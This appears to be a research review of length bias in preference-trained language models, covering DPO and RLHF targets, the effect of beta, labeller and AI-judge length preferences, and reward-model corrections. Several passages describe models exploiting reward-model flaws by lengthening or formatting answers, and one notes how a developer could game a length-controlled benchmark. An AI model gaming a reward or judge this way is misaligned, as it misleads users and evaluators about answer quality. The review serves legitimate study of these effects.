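The extra length did not always come with better answers. AlpacaEval 2.0's length-controlled win rate corrects for the AI judge's preference for long answers. In the *Accelerated Preference Optimization* run, this score rose every round, from 25.4% to 30.0%. In the *Self-Play Preference Optimization* run, it ended at 22.3%, down from 23.8%, although the answers had grown by 27%.

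Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, compared preference labels from a separate reward model with labels from the trained model's own implicit reward (SPA). The model's answers averaged 901 characters before preference training and 1,409 after a first round of DPO. Four more rounds followed, each with 5,000 new prompts. With labels from the separate reward model, answers averaged 1,418 characters after the first of these rounds and 1,709 after the fourth. With SPA, answers reached 2,412 characters.

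Simple compounding doesn't explain these two runs. The run with a separate reward model used $\beta = 0.01$ in the later rounds, while SPA used 0.1. If both had fully optimized the same reward, the run with the smaller $\beta$ would have moved much further in the same direction, yet its responses lengthened less. Either the rewards differed or training stopped well short of the optimum, and we can't tell which from average lengths.

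Kim and colleagues' method adds instructions to SPA that keep the mix of qualities in the answers, such as depth and clarity, close to that in the original preference data. With this method, answers grew only from 1,135 to 1,187 characters over the four rounds. The method contains no length term, so some of the growth in answer length under SPA alone probably came from a drift towards qualities that take more words, such as depth.

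Answers can also get shorter from round to round. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (2024), average length on Arena-Hard rose from 651 to 718 to 802 in a run with 10,000 prompts per round. In a run with 20,000 prompts per round, it fell from 625 to 601 to 564, and the benchmark score fell as well. Both runs used an extra loss term with a length penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't explain why length rose in one and fell in the other.

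### Rankings that survive training

Actual training may preserve more of the starting model than the target formula requires. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, studied how often a model gives the preferred response in a labelled pair a higher probability than the rejected one. They call this ranking accuracy. If a fraction $\alpha$ of labellers prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$, the target satisfies

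$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For a 60% preference at $\beta = 0.1$, the last factor is about 58, as in the planet example. If the starting model made the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the rejected response would still be more likely even after perfect optimisation.

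Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate an idealised ranking accuracy for four chat models of about 7 billion parameters, on pairs that several people had labelled. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the idealised accuracy was 99% at the median value of $\beta$, and the measured accuracy was 42%. Dividing each log probability by the response's length changed these to 98% and 54%. Across all four models, with and without this division, the idealised accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points higher than the measured accuracy.

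The idealised figures are probably too high. When every labeller agreed on a pair, the researchers set $\alpha$ just below 1, so the target reverses almost any ranking in the starting model. With only a few labellers per pair, agreement among all of them is weak evidence of a preference that strong. The models also may not have been trained on these pairs, so some of the gap could come from poor generalisation.

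A second experiment avoids both problems by following pairs in the training data. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. When the model's loss on held-out pairs was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly. The loss had fallen mainly because the model became more confident about pairs it already ranked correctly.

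The starting model's length habits can pass into the trained model because DPO's loss rewards change relative to the starting model. Suppose the starting model makes the rejected response 100 times as likely as the preferred one. At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on that pair starts at 0.693 and must fall below 0.489 before the preferred response becomes more likely. If the ratio is $e^{50}$, which small differences per token can produce over a few hundred tokens, the loss must fall below 0.007.

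Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to how long a model's answers are. Each additional token usually lowers the probability of a response, so a long preferred answer can be less likely than a short rejected one. The model can still write mostly long answers, because there are many more possible long answers than short ones. The experiments do suggest that DPO can stop far from its target. But if it fell short to the same degree on all responses, length would change too little rather than too much, so incomplete training alone does not explain excess length.

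### Changing β or the reference model

The formula predicts that a smaller $\beta$ will overturn more of the starting model's rankings. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports this result for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Its ranking accuracy was 43.5% before training, 49.5% after DPO at $\beta = 0.1$, and 70.4% at $\beta = 0.005$. However, quality, measured by length-controlled win rate, peaked at 16.3% at $\beta = 0.01$ and fell to 12.4% at $\beta = 0.005$.

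They also report that a smaller $\beta$ generally led to longer outputs, but they don't give a length for each value. Among frequent tokens, DPO most reduced the probability of the one that ends a response. That probability fell by a factor of more than 10,000 on average, and it fell further with smaller values of $\beta$.

In their comparison of loss functions, average output length was 205 before training and 359 after DPO. Replacing the reference with a model's probability for the response without its prompt gave an average of 389. Removing the reference, so that the implicit reward became $\beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, gave 745.

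Removing the reference may lengthen responses because the target becomes proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, as if the starting model gave every possible sequence of tokens the same probability. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^\ell$ sequences of length $\ell$, so a uniform distribution puts almost all its probability on the longest sequences allowed. A loss without a reference therefore isn't length-neutral. The model trained without a reference stayed far from this extreme, and its $\beta$ was 100 rather than DPO's 0.01, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra length came from removing the reference.

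Researchers have also tried better reference models, but they have mostly measured quality. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) builds each round's reference by merging models from earlier rounds. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 38.8% in the third round, compared with 23.4% for ordinary iterative DPO. Because that score adjusts for length, it doesn't measure whether the merged reference made answers shorter.

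Liu, Liu and Cohan came closer to a direct test of inheritance by using one model as the reference while training another. With a stronger Mistral model as the reference, the first Mistral model's score rose from 16.3% to 20.3%. Using a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters instead lowered the score to 15.4%. In theory, the trained model's length habits should come from the reference, even though training starts from a different model's weights. These results are again quality scores, so they don't show whether output lengths followed the reference or the starting model.

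## How a labeller's preference for length is passed on and amplified

If labellers choose long answers more often than short ones, a model's answers can get longer even under perfect optimisation. How much of the lengthening this could explain depends on how strongly real labellers favour length and how much a small $\beta$ magnifies that preference.

### How strongly people favour longer answers

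Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which runs the site, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these votes, with a strength score for each AI model and terms for the length and formatting of the answers. The coefficient for length was 0.249, and those for lists, headers and bold text were all 0.031 or less. If two models were equally strong, a length difference of one normalised unit would therefore give the longer answer $\sigma(0.249) \approx 56\%$ of the votes. When the regression left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

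The more two replies differ in length, the more often users prefer the longer one. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat service that asks users to compare two replies during their own conversations, with the option to declare a tie. A reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. These figures are not adjusted for differences in quality. Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, even when the regression controlled for length and formatting. People presumably don't enjoy waiting, so this result suggests that the regression omits some aspect of quality, which could also inflate the estimated effect of length.

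In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of multilingual answers, people's preference for the longer answer grew with the difference in length but weakened once the difference passed 100 words. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and direct answers to straightforward questions. An average of 56% could therefore combine a strong preference for length on some prompts with a preference for brevity on others.

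None of this evidence holds answer quality fixed, so it shows a preference for length but not how much of that preference is spurious. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps can make an answer both longer and better.

### How strongly AI judges favour longer answers

When an AI model labels the data, the true preference classifier describes that model's choices, even if people would disagree with them. A model trained on those labels could therefore write far more than its readers want and still have no excess length by that standard.

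In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), four AI judges compared summaries of 200 science articles. The longer summary won about 74% of the pairs that a judge decided, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer than losers on average. The researchers then made the summarising models rewrite their summaries to a fixed word budget. This cut the average gap to about one word, and the longer summary's win rate fell to 57%. One extra word is unlikely to sway a judge, so the remaining 7 points above 50% probably come from something that accompanies length. For example, one model's summaries might be both slightly longer and slightly better. The same explanation could account for part of the original 74%.

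*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality more cleanly by comparing answers with padded versions that contain no new facts. Three judges favoured the padding, scoring +0.40, +0.44 and +0.24 on a scale where zero means indifference, while Claude slightly disfavoured it at −0.12. All four usually chose a complete answer over a truncated one, so they could recognise useful length. This is good evidence that some AI judges, but not all, have a spurious length preference. *AudioJudge* (2025) found a similar preference in models that judge speech. When two spoken answers had equal ratings, every model tended to pick the longer one.

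It is less clear whether AI judges favour length more than people do. In *PARIKSHA*, the AI judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people favoured length slightly more. But AI judges and people differed sharply over length in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, whose controlled comparisons isolate its effect better.

### Desirability and information mass

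*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT-4 generally preferred longer answers to creative prompts, but warned that the longer answers might simply have been better. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two explanations by splitting judged quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is the probability that a judge would accept a response, and it depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate with conditional entropy. They assume that quality rises with the sum of the two and that length affects quality only through information mass.

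They tested this by instructing GPT-4 to answer in different styles and having GPT-4 compare the results with its ordinary answers. When they pasted the same answer three times, which tripled its length without adding information, its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of unrelated details also lost. But when GPT-4 was told only to be concise, its answers won 16% of the time, and when it was told only to be detailed, they won 66% of the time. People who judged the same comparisons chose the concise answers 11% of the time and the detailed ones 62% of the time.

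This suggests that people and GPT-4 both reward information more than length itself. Such a preference is deserved if the reader wants the information, but conditional entropy doesn't measure whether the reader wants it. In the planet example, stating Jupiter's width adds information mass whether or not the person asked for it. In a similar case from Hu and colleagues, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, and GPT-4 preferred an answer of several hundred words while people preferred a shorter one. A preference for information, like a preference for length, can therefore be partly deserved and partly spurious.

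### Estimating the preference at equal length

Another approach is to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced the length-controlled win rate used in several of the iterative DPO runs described earlier. They fit a regression to an AI judge's choices between a model's answers and those of a fixed baseline model:

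$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is the strength of the length effect. The last term allows for the difficulty of each instruction. Because $\tanh$ levels off, each additional word matters less as the gap widens. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with the length term set to zero.

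The correction greatly reduces the benefit of verbosity. When one version of GPT-4 was told to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena voters also favour length, so the higher correlation shows that the corrected ranking is closer to people's choices, but not that it measures quality independently of length.

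The method assumes that a given difference in length has the same effect on the log odds for every instruction. It also treats the whole effect of length as unwanted, so it can remove credit for useful information along with credit for padding. And it assumes that nothing outside the regression affects both length and quality. Dubois and colleagues describe how a developer could exploit this last assumption by truncating a model's weak answers. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and raise the model's score. They limit this by restricting the size of the length coefficient.

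Hu and colleagues instead compare each answer with a reference answer from the same 200-word range. The table shows win rates for GPT-4 under three instructions, the last of which calls for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

| Instruction | People, usual reference | People, reference of similar length | Length-controlled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 29.6% | 35.2% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 56.0% | 54.1% |
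| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 58.9% | 49.4% |

They criticise the length-controlled estimate for differing so much from the first column. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because the first column includes the effect of length that the method is meant to remove. The second column is a better test. The estimate differs from it by about 6, 2 and 10 points, and the largest error penalises the answers that people liked best. The second column is also imperfect, because a 50-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word reference.

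Length matching also gives a rough estimate of how much of DPO's benefit comes from longer answers. In tests of the TÜLU 2 models, DPO lengthened answers by about 40%. With GPT-4 as the judge, it raised the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate by 4.7 points against the usual reference and by 3.2 points against references of similar length. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. By this estimate, most of the gain came from something other than length.

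### How a 55% preference becomes an 88% share

Even a modest preference can have a large effect on the target distribution. Suppose a model can give either a short answer of 100 tokens or a long one of 200, and the starting model gives each half the time. Labellers prefer the long answer 55% of the time, which makes the reward gap $\ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.201$. The target formula then gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{long})}{\pi^*(\text{short})} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

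At $\beta = 1$ the ratio is 1.22, so the long answer's share is $1.22/2.22 = 55\%$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $1.222^{10} \approx 7.44$ and the share is $7.44/8.44 = 88\%$. The mean length is then $0.88 \times 200 + 0.12 \times 100 = 188$ tokens, up from 150. At $\beta = 0.05$ the ratio is about 55 and the share is 98%.

The following table gives the long answer's share of the target for three strengths of preference.

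| | 51% prefer long | 55% prefer long | 60% prefer long |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 51% | 55% | 60% |
| β = 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| β = 0.05 | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| β = 0.01 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, writing the long answer 88% of the time instead of 50% raises the expected reward by 0.077 and adds a penalty of only 0.033. DPO has the same target. At its optimum, the learned classifier still gives the long answer a 55% chance of winning, even though the model writes that answer 88% of the time.

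The amplification works in either direction. If labellers preferred the short answer 55% of the time, the target at $\beta = 0.1$ would give the short answer 88% of the time, with a mean length of 112 tokens.

When there are many possible answers, lowering $\beta$ concentrates the target on those with the highest reward. *MIRO* (2025), a paper on image generation, proves this for the same formula. If reward depended only on length, answers would therefore approach the length that labellers liked best. For example, labellers who preferred 200 tokens to both 100 and 400 would not push a model towards 400. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when a network can't represent the ideal target, a small $\beta$ can drive training towards a few acceptable outputs, which would reduce variety further.

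### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the KL-penalised objective is itself biased, even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Their standard is preference matching, under which a model should give the long answer 55% of the time if 55% of labellers prefer it to the short one.

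Xiao and colleagues' main argument concerns the starting model. At $\beta = 1$, the target odds are the starting odds multiplied by the preference odds, so the target matches the labellers only if the starting model is evenly split. If the starting model gave the long answer 20% of the time, the target would give it 23% of the time. If it almost never gave one of the answers, the target would almost never give it either, whatever the labellers preferred. They call this extreme case preference collapse. They add in an appendix that a $\beta$ below 1 also amplifies the majority preference. At $\beta = 0.1$ with an evenly split starting model, any preference above 70% becomes a share above 99%. The growth from 150 to 188 tokens involves a small $\beta$ and no imbalance in the starting model.

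They also sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the starting model often gave one response an overwhelmingly higher probability than the other. They suspect that length is partly responsible, because longer responses tend to be less probable. As with ranking accuracy, the lower probability of each long response doesn't mean that long responses are rare as a group.

Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety:

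$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y) - \ln \pi(y)\big], \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(y')}}$$

They show that any penalty or bonus that produces preference matching must satisfy a differential equation. The solution is $-\ln \pi(y)$ plus terms that don't affect the optimum. In the two-answer case, a model optimized with this term gives the long answer 55% of the time, whatever the starting model.

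The method produced unnatural text when applied directly to language models, including one output that repeated "thank" hundreds of times. Meaningless token sequences vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and the new objective does not use the starting model to rule them out. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new term only where the starting model's probability is above a threshold and keep the usual penalty elsewhere. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

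Preference matching did not make answers shorter, and with OPT-1.3B, the smaller of the two models, it raised the average output length from 89–111 tokens under ordinary RLHF to 229–257. Many of the averages were close to 256, so some outputs may have reached a length limit. The increase may have the same cause as in DPO without a reference model, where weakening the starting model's influence favours long responses because there are far more possible long responses than short ones.

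### Whether amplified length is an artefact

A defender of RLHF could reply that maximising reward was never meant to reproduce the split of opinion among labellers. Suppose 70% of labellers choose a correct answer and 30% choose an incorrect one because they miss its error. A model that gave the correct answer only 70% of the time would be worse than one that always gave it. Xiao and colleagues partly accept this, since they require preference matching only for prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

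The reply is partly right even for matters of taste. If 55% of users want long answers and 45% want short ones, always writing long answers satisfies 55% of users. Writing long answers at random 55% of the time, and short ones otherwise, satisfies only $0.55^2 + 0.45^2 = 50.5\%$. But if the model always writes long answers, the same 45% of users never get the answer they want. Finding out which length a particular user prefers is better than either policy.

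Mean length increases from 155 tokens at $\beta = 1$ to 188 at $\beta = 0.1$. This increase is an artefact of the objective if the goal is to match preferences. If the goal is to maximise reward, it is the intended result, and can be changed by altering the labels or $\beta$. Either way, the objective contains no preference for length of its own, and the increase is not excess length.

The best case for calling the amplification an artefact is that its size is largely a side effect of $\beta$, which developers choose for other purposes. Rafailov and colleagues' reasons for the penalty don't determine how completely a 55% majority should prevail. Xiao and colleagues suggest that $\beta$ might also compensate for a reward model whose scores are on the wrong scale, in which case a value other than 1 could bring the target closer to people's real preferences.

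### When one reward stands for many labellers

A pooled preference of 55% for long answers can hide strong disagreement. Suppose half of the labellers choose the long answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. The average is 55%, and if the labels don't record who made them, they look the same as labels from people who all slightly prefer length. At $\beta = 0.1$, training on the pooled labels again gives a target of 88% long answers. Training separately on each group's labels would give the first group long answers almost always and the second group almost never.

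Disagreement can also produce preferences that the Bradley-Terry model cannot fit. If a third answer of 300 tokens is added, and every extra 100 tokens changes the reward by the same amount within each group, the first group prefers 300 tokens to 100 in 98.8% of comparisons and the second group does so in 5.9%. No single reward can reproduce the pooled preferences. The best fit, if each pair appears equally often in the data, is as follows.

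| Comparison | Pooled labellers choose the longer | Fitted Bradley-Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens against 100 | 55.0% | 52.4% |
| 300 tokens against 200 | 55.0% | 52.4% |
| 300 tokens against 100 | 52.3% | 54.9% |

The fitted reward overstates the advantage of the longest answer over the shortest, however many labels there are. If the model starts out giving the three answers equally often, the fitted reward's target at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the longest one 66% of the time, and the mean length rises from 200 tokens to 257. The excess part of this growth has no definite value until someone decides how to combine the two groups' preferences, because the target formula needs a reward and no reward matches these labellers exactly.

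Circular preferences would cause the same difficulty, but they may be rare among AI judges. Zarei and colleagues looked for cycles in sets of three summaries where the judge's choices didn't change when the summaries swapped places, and found them in at most 1.7% of those sets. In the worst cases, fewer than a quarter of all sets met that condition. When the judges had to pick a winner, they changed their choice after a swap in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout. A reward that depends only on the prompt and the response can't represent an effect of order. If developers randomise the order, these reversals act like coin tosses and pull the pooled preference towards 50%.

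## How reward models come to overvalue length

A reward model can favour length even when the labellers don't care about it. A model fitted to finite, noisy comparisons gives weight to whatever predicts the labels, and length is often the easiest predictor to learn.

### Why length gets credit for quality

A reward model can detect a response's length far more easily than a factual error or a gap in an argument. Preferred answers also tend to be longer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers Chatbot Arena users preferred averaged 192 words, while those they rejected averaged 160. When GPT-4 chose between answers on AlpacaEval, the ones it preferred averaged 325 words and the ones it rejected averaged 239.

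A simplified, invented case shows how length can pick up credit that belongs to quality. Suppose labellers care only about quality, and that quality and length, both measured in standard deviations, have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$ in the training data. The reward model can read quality only with a random error of variance $v$. The weights that best predict the true reward are then

$$w_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{1+v-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{length}} = \frac{\rho\, v}{1+v-\rho^2}$$

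If the reading of quality is exact, length gets no weight. As the reading gets worse, weight moves from quality to length. The last two columns of the table show how many standard deviations the target's average length grows by at $\beta = 1$, assuming all variables are normally distributed.

| Error variance | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Growth if the starting model's answers resemble the data | Growth if its long answers are no better than its short ones |
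|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

When the starting model's answers resemble the training data, measuring quality less accurately doesn't change length growth. The learned reward still rises with length at the right average rate, so none of the growth is excess. At an error variance of 1, however, the target gains only 57% as much quality as it would with an exact measurement. If the starting model's long answers are no better than its short ones, the true target doesn't lengthen, and all the growth is excess. In this case, misplaced credit causes excess length only when length is a poorer sign of quality in the model's own answers than it was in the training data.

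*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of the same mechanism. A hidden factor raised both the quality and the length of a response, and preferences depended only on quality. A regression that used a noisy measure of quality still gave length a weight of about 0.53.

Longer answers can also score higher when the reward comes from a checklist rather than comparisons. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) on training with rubrics that put 90% of their weight on things an answer should contain. Longer answers to the same prompt met more of those criteria, and training again made answers longer.

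### Length and reward in three data sets

Singhal and colleagues ran the most detailed early experiments on this question in 2023, using models with 7 billion parameters. They trained a reward model on each of three data sets and then trained a language model against it with PPO. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. In Stack, the labels came from upvotes on technical questions. In RLCD, which is synthetic, a model was told to write good or poor replies, and each reply was labeled according to the instruction that produced it.

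| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Labels that favour the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain within the same length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they measure the relationship that makes a target distribution longer. They show that little else in the reward was competing with length, but they don't show by themselves that the reward overvalues length. A reward model that had learned only the labellers' slight length preference, and had learned it exactly, could also have a correlation close to 1.

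To find out where the gains in reward came from, the researchers sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from answers getting longer. Because the WebGPT answers from before and after training barely overlapped in length, the researchers repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as strong. In that test, improvement among answers of the same length accounted for 15% of the gain on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's higher share may partly reflect a limit of 256 tokens, which left its answers little room to grow. The method also counts any improvement that needs more words as a gain from length.

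Next they replaced the learned reward with one that depended only on length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This reward peaks at a chosen target length $L$. A panel of simulated judges built on OpenAI models compared the results with the starting model's answers.

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
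| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The judges' own preference for length, if they have one, can't fully explain these results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and lost slightly more often than it won, while the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model lengthened its answers with description instead. On WebGPT, the learned reward produced answers averaging 230 tokens, almost twice as long as the length-only model's, and its win rate was two percentage points higher.

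### The "easy" examples and what balancing fixed

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores on each training pair. For most pairs the gap stayed near zero, meaning that the model had learned little about them. They then grouped the pairs by average gap. The larger the gap in favour of the preferred answer, the more often that answer was the longer one. When the model strongly favoured the rejected answer, that answer was nearly always the longer one. A small set of "easy" pairs in which the preferred answer was longer may therefore have influenced the reward disproportionately.

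An obvious remedy is to balance the data. The researchers discarded pairs until the longer answer was preferred half the time at each size of length difference. As an alternative, they kept all the pairs and added new ones in which an answer to the given prompt was preferred to an answer to a different prompt. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by its correlation with length.

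| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced data | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing worked best on Stack. The correlation between length and reward disappeared, the reward model stayed well above chance, and PPO then shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148. These answers beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation but left the reward model barely better than chance, so the original model had apparently learned little except length. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. Balancing equalises how often long answers win, but a reward model can still learn from features that accompany length, such as extra detail.

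Adding mismatched answers roughly halved the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence for estimation error, because a reward that relied less on length predicted the labels at least as well. However, the change shortened the trained model's answers only on WebGPT, to 139 tokens. On RLCD they grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 under ordinary PPO. The researchers also tried changing PPO, for example by omitting long outputs from training. Whenever training succeeded, answers were still longer than the starting model's, which suggests that the reward was causing the increase.

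Moving from a 7-billion-parameter Llama reward model to a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model raised accuracy only slightly, which suggested that larger reward models were not an easy solution. But this test did not measure reliance on length, and both models are small by current standards.

When a reward model was trained to prefer harmless answers, its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with answer length, and PPO against it did not lengthen answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless. A reward model fitted to comparisons can therefore favour long or short answers, depending on which win in the data.

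Later small models had similar trouble with harder features. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the prompts in a test set with the words "empty prompt" or with unrelated prompts. One reward model's accuracy was 63.9% with the original prompts, 64.1% with "empty prompt" and 64.4% with unrelated prompts. A model that judges helpfulness should do much worse without the question, so this one must have relied mostly on properties of the answers alone. Length was one such property, since the preferred answer was longer in 60% of the pairs.

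### How a small amount of biased data can matter

A few clear examples can outweigh a large, ambiguous data set. Zhang and colleagues removed every pair containing bold text or lists from a set of comparisons, then added pairs whose answers differed only in formatting. They labelled the formatted answer as preferred and trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the mixture. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the formatted answer in 200 new pairs of this kind.

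| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

For lists, about one biased pair in 700 was enough to produce most of the effect. These pairs are unusually informative because only formatting can explain the label and no remaining pairs contradict it. The experiment didn't test length, where the same proportion of biased pairs would probably have less effect, since ordinary data sets contain many pairs in which the shorter answer wins. Still, the result suggests that an average over the whole data set, such as 56% of labels favouring the longer answer, poorly predicts what a reward model will learn.

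Optimisation then magnifies the preference. Best-of-n sampling generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. If a model uses lists 20% of the time and the reward model always prefers a list, the best of eight answers will contain a list 83% of the time ($1 - 0.8^8$). *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect with length. When an ordinary reward model was used to choose among eight answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the chosen answers averaged 179 tokens, compared with 123 for a reward model corrected for length.

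Zhang and colleagues also compared one offline run of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three successive rounds of 20,000, using a reward model that they had biased towards both formats. After its first round, the iterative model used the formats about as often as the offline model did after all 60,000 prompts, and its use of them kept rising. PPO also increased their use more than offline DPO did. The researchers argue that adding formatting is easier than improving content, and that models learn to exploit this faster when training keeps sampling from them as they change. The iterative run also updated the reference model each round, so compounding of the kind described earlier would have contributed.

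### Corrections as tests of the explanation

If errors in the reward model lengthen answers, correcting the reward should shorten them without making them worse. Researchers have tried at least five kinds of correction, which differ in what they assume about length and true quality.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model with two outputs whose sum has to predict the preference labels. Training pushes the first output to correlate with length and the second not to, and reinforcement learning uses only the second. This assumes that true quality has no linear correlation with length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead corrects the scores of a reward model that has already been trained. It estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it, which assumes that long and short answers are equally good on average.

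Zhao and colleagues allow the relationship between length and reward to be curved. They train a small network to predict reward from length, then train the reward model to be uncorrelated with that prediction. In their fitted curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens and then flattened or fell slightly. They acknowledge that people's true preferences may depend on length.

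*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) penalises the mutual information between the reward model's internal representation and which answer is longer. Mutual information measures any statistical dependence, including kinds that correlation misses, so the method rests on a stronger assumption in principle, that knowing which answer is longer should reveal nothing about which is better.

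Cai and colleagues object to separating quality from length altogether, since a user may ask for a particular length. To make length count when the prompt makes it relevant, they add training pairs that keep the response fixed and vary the prompt. A preferred response should score higher with its original prompt than with one that adds a length limit the response breaks, while a rejected response should score higher when the prompt adds a limit that it meets.

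| Correction | Change in the reward model | Length of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Accuracy 70.1% → 69.2%; rank correlation with length 0.42 → 0.01 | Compared at equal lengths |
| Huang and colleagues | Average correlation with length 0.29 → 0.02 | Close to the starting model's, after DPO |
| Zhao and colleagues | Accuracy 70.1% → 69.8% | 254 → 174 tokens, after DPO |
| Li and colleagues | Correlation with length 0.53 → 0.47 | 754 → 679 tokens, after PPO |
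| Cai and colleagues | Accuracy on length-balanced pairs 59.3% → 73.1% | 597 → 277, after PPO |

Answer quality did not fall with the corrections, which is stronger evidence than shorter answers alone, because any length penalty shortens answers whether or not their length was justified. With Zhao and colleagues' correction, the ordinary win rate after DPO rose from 61.7% to 67.3%, even though the GPT-4 judge tends to favour longer answers and the corrected model's were about a third shorter. In the *ODIN* experiments, eight college students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from the corrected reward. A version of Huang and colleagues' correction combined with a simple length penalty raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by an average of 3.1 points across 33 models.

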